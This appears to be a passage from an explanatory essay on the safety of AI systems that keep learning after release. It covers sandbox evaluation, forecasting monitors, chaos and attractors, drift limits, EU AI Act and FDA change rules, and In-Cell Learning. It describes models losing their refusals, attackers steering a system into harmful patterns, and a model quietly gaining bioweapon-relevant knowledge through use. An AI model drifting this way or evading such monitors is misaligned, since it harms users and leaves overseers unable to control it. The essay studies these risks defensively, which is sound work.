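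Before release, evaluators would map the profiles the system can reach. They would run many copies in a closed test environment and give each a long series of sessions. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, including attacks. Others would interact with simulated users who respond to their answers, or would choose their own next tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and test each copy.

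Suppose evaluators run 1,000 copies of a model through six months of simulated use and none becomes dangerous. With 95% confidence, the true rate at which copies become dangerous is below about 0.3%. Among a million customers, that could mean up to 3,000 dangerous versions. The calculation also assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones, which would be hard to establish for a product that people use in so many ways.

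The sandbox records would then serve as training data for a monitor. The monitor would use a system's present state and upcoming inputs to forecast its later profile, and would estimate the forecast's uncertainty. If it forecast a 20% chance that one customer's version would refuse fewer than 95% of harmful requests within a month, an operator might pause that version's learning. The map would be most useful for judging the risk from ordinary use, and the forecasts for noticing an attacker who is steering the system toward an unusual profile.

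In one early example cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. Predicting months of changes to the weights would be much harder.

### Chaos and hidden destinations

Forecasts work best when small differences between two systems stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain horizon even though meteorologists understand the equations well. If d₀ is the difference at the start, then after time t it is roughly

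d(t) = d₀ e^{λt}

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose differences between two copies of CodeBot double every week. A difference a thousand times too small to matter would matter after ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a little over three weeks.

A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and is hard to move out of. For example, a memory store may retrieve old notes that lead the system to write more notes like them. If every sandbox run starts in conditions that lead to a harmless pattern, the evaluators may never see a harmful one. An attacker could look for inputs that push the system into a harmful pattern, and the behaviour could persist after the attack ends.

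Two nearly identical copies that drift apart can reveal chaos, and one run can reveal a new attractor, but no number of runs without these problems can rule either out. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these obstacles plausible and leave experiments to determine how severe they are. They recommend starting with today's systems, which already learn through context and stored notes, and designing future ones to be easier to predict. For example, an update rule could make different paths converge, or a circuit-breaker could stop or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. They admit that developers could choose not to design systems this way.

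They also answer several objections. The programme may fail if no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, but they reply that only experiments of this kind could show that none can. They argue that output filters are not enough, because a filter may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. Others might prefer to test after every learning step, as researchers do in traditional online learning, but that suits systems with a few well-defined tasks. Finally, they argue that if users can already build agents that nobody tested in advance, that is another reason to study how systems develop.

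A harder objection is that developers already test what a model could become by fine-tuning it and trying to provoke its worst behaviour before release. If the most dangerous version that experts can produce is still harmless, exactly how the model changes after release hardly matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this practice ignores information about each deployment. Their reply is convincing for refusals, which may survive in one customer's version and disappear in another's. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge, because a worst-case test might cover most of what a system could learn. But such a test could miss a case Wilf-Townsend describes, in which a model slowly gains knowledge relevant to biological weapons from its work in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory.

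### Drift limits, logs and protected parts

Forecasting would be easier if developers restricted how far a system could change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests a drift limit, with an automatic retest when a system moves too far from the version that evaluators examined. This depends on choosing the right measure of change. Changes in the weights are easy to measure but a poor guide to behaviour, as was shown when GPT-6 Astra made a tiny but effective edit to a small model. Comparing answers to a set of prompts is more informative, but it detects drift only on those prompts and others like them.

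The essay also proposes detailed logs of what a system learned. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends recording the model version, instruction, sensor readings, action, outcome and any human intervention for each experience. These logs would help investigators trace an accident and engineers reverse a bad update. But they record what went into the training, and its effects can be hard to predict from that. An engineer who read the hurricane text in the log of Sun and colleagues' experiment would be unlikely to guess that the model would start calling human skin vermilion. Logs of private conversations also need protection.

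Another proposal is to divide the model into a stable part that would hold the safety behaviour and a changeable part that learns. The essay itself notes that current models use the same weights for both. Freezing the original weights and training an adapter does not solve this, because the adapter can override a refusal that the original weights would have produced. It is probably more practical to put the stable part outside the model, as a filter that does not learn from users. Such a filter also has limits, because its developers calibrated it on the system as it was at release.

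The essay presents looking inside the model as a more promising approach. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check after each update whether those features still worked, perhaps before any change showed up in the model's answers. The essay compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself. But current methods map a fixed model, and there are no mature tools for tracking such features through a series of updates.

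Repeated certification, in which evaluators approve each new version or monitor the system continuously, is the most dependable of these proposals because it examines the system actually in use. *Physical AI* recommends updating a model offline, testing it on new tasks, old tasks and safety requirements together, and deploying it only if it meets thresholds set in advance. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a fast version of this process, with automated tests. The system no longer learns from each experience as it happens, but that seems a minor drawback for weights that many customers share.

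### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act already covers some systems that keep learning. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Article 43* of the Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered the changes.

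The Act also requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. The European Commission's *Article 15* describes these loops as biased outputs that influence a system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool learns from which applicants get interviews, and managers mostly interview the people it ranks highly. Any bias in its rankings would then shape the data it learns from, which would reinforce the bias.

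These rules do not yet apply in full. A July 2026 law amended the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the political agreement behind the law postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. The amendments also affect Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet include them, so the wording of the exception may have changed.

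CERRE, a European think tank whose project had support from companies including Microsoft and Apple, explains that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so providers have reason to describe their planned changes broadly. Even a planned change can cause problems in other systems. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch patients afterwards. A planned update improves the first system for elderly patients but shifts its risk scores, and the second system, though unchanged, may then give worse warnings.

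The exception would do little for most general-purpose assistants, which never had a conformity assessment for a specific purpose. As CERRE points out, that leaves no approved baseline for comparison. Other rules for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computing power was used in training, which Wilf-Townsend warns becomes a less reliable guide if models gain abilities during use. It also becomes less clear who is responsible for harm. In his example, an insurance agent's everyday use makes a model discriminate against clients, although its developer had taken effective precautions and the agent intended no harm.

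The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, how they will develop and test it, and its likely effect. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. The document is guidance, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities.

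A change plan suits a device with one measurable job. The maker of software that detects tumours on scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each update only if it still found at least 95% of tumours in a reserved test set. A company could write a similar plan for the accountant's assistant if all the assistant learned was when each customer's financial year began. But CodeBot's developer couldn't list in advance everything users might teach it, and would struggle to choose tests that covered all of it.

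### Keeping the certified file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, try to let a model learn without changing the file that evaluators approved. They argue that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, because every update normally produces a new file, and the safety reviews, benchmark reports and integration tests all refer to the old one.

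Their method uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model can store only 16 different codes for a weight, so each code represents a range of values, which they call a cell. Suppose the stored values are 0.2 apart and one weight is stored as 0.4. Any value between 0.3 and 0.5 rounds to 0.4. Training can therefore move the weight that the model actually uses to 0.47, and rounding it will still recover the original 0.4. To keep it inside the cell, the software calculates

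w_used = w_stored + M tanh(u)

where u is a number that training adjusts and M is the largest move allowed, just under 0.1 in this example. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no training step can push the weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model exactly.

Liu and colleagues wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into several published models this way. In a longer test, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on six tasks in turn, rehearsing earlier material throughout. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it learned new tasks less well as the sequence went on, and in one run initial recall fell from 0.761 to 0.376.

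The cells also fill up, and the operator then has to round the updated weights to new codes. This makes room for more learning and creates what the team calls a major version. In the team's tests, this rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Because a major version is a different file, the team's reasoning implies that the operator would have to rebuild its certification.

Between major versions, the method guarantees that the operator can recover the approved file bit for bit, withdraw an update completely, and know the furthest that any weight can move. It doesn't guarantee that the updated model behaves like the approved one, because billions of small changes can together ruin a model. Liu and colleagues "do not claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". When they forced an update that had gone badly wrong into the cells, every weight stayed within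 its limit, but the model gave the right token an average probability of only about one in two million. Even over one full cycle of updates that had gone as planned, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary adapter, stored separately from the weights, also leaves the approved file unchanged. Confining the update to the cells does seem to reduce damage to other abilities, since it reduced forgetting in all 16 of the runs that converged and allowed the comparison. For certification, though, the practical benefit is mainly that the operator can reliably undo an update. If CodeBot's refusals fell to 95%, its operator could withdraw the update and return to the model that passed the original tests. Those tests would still not cover the answers CodeBot gave while the update was active.
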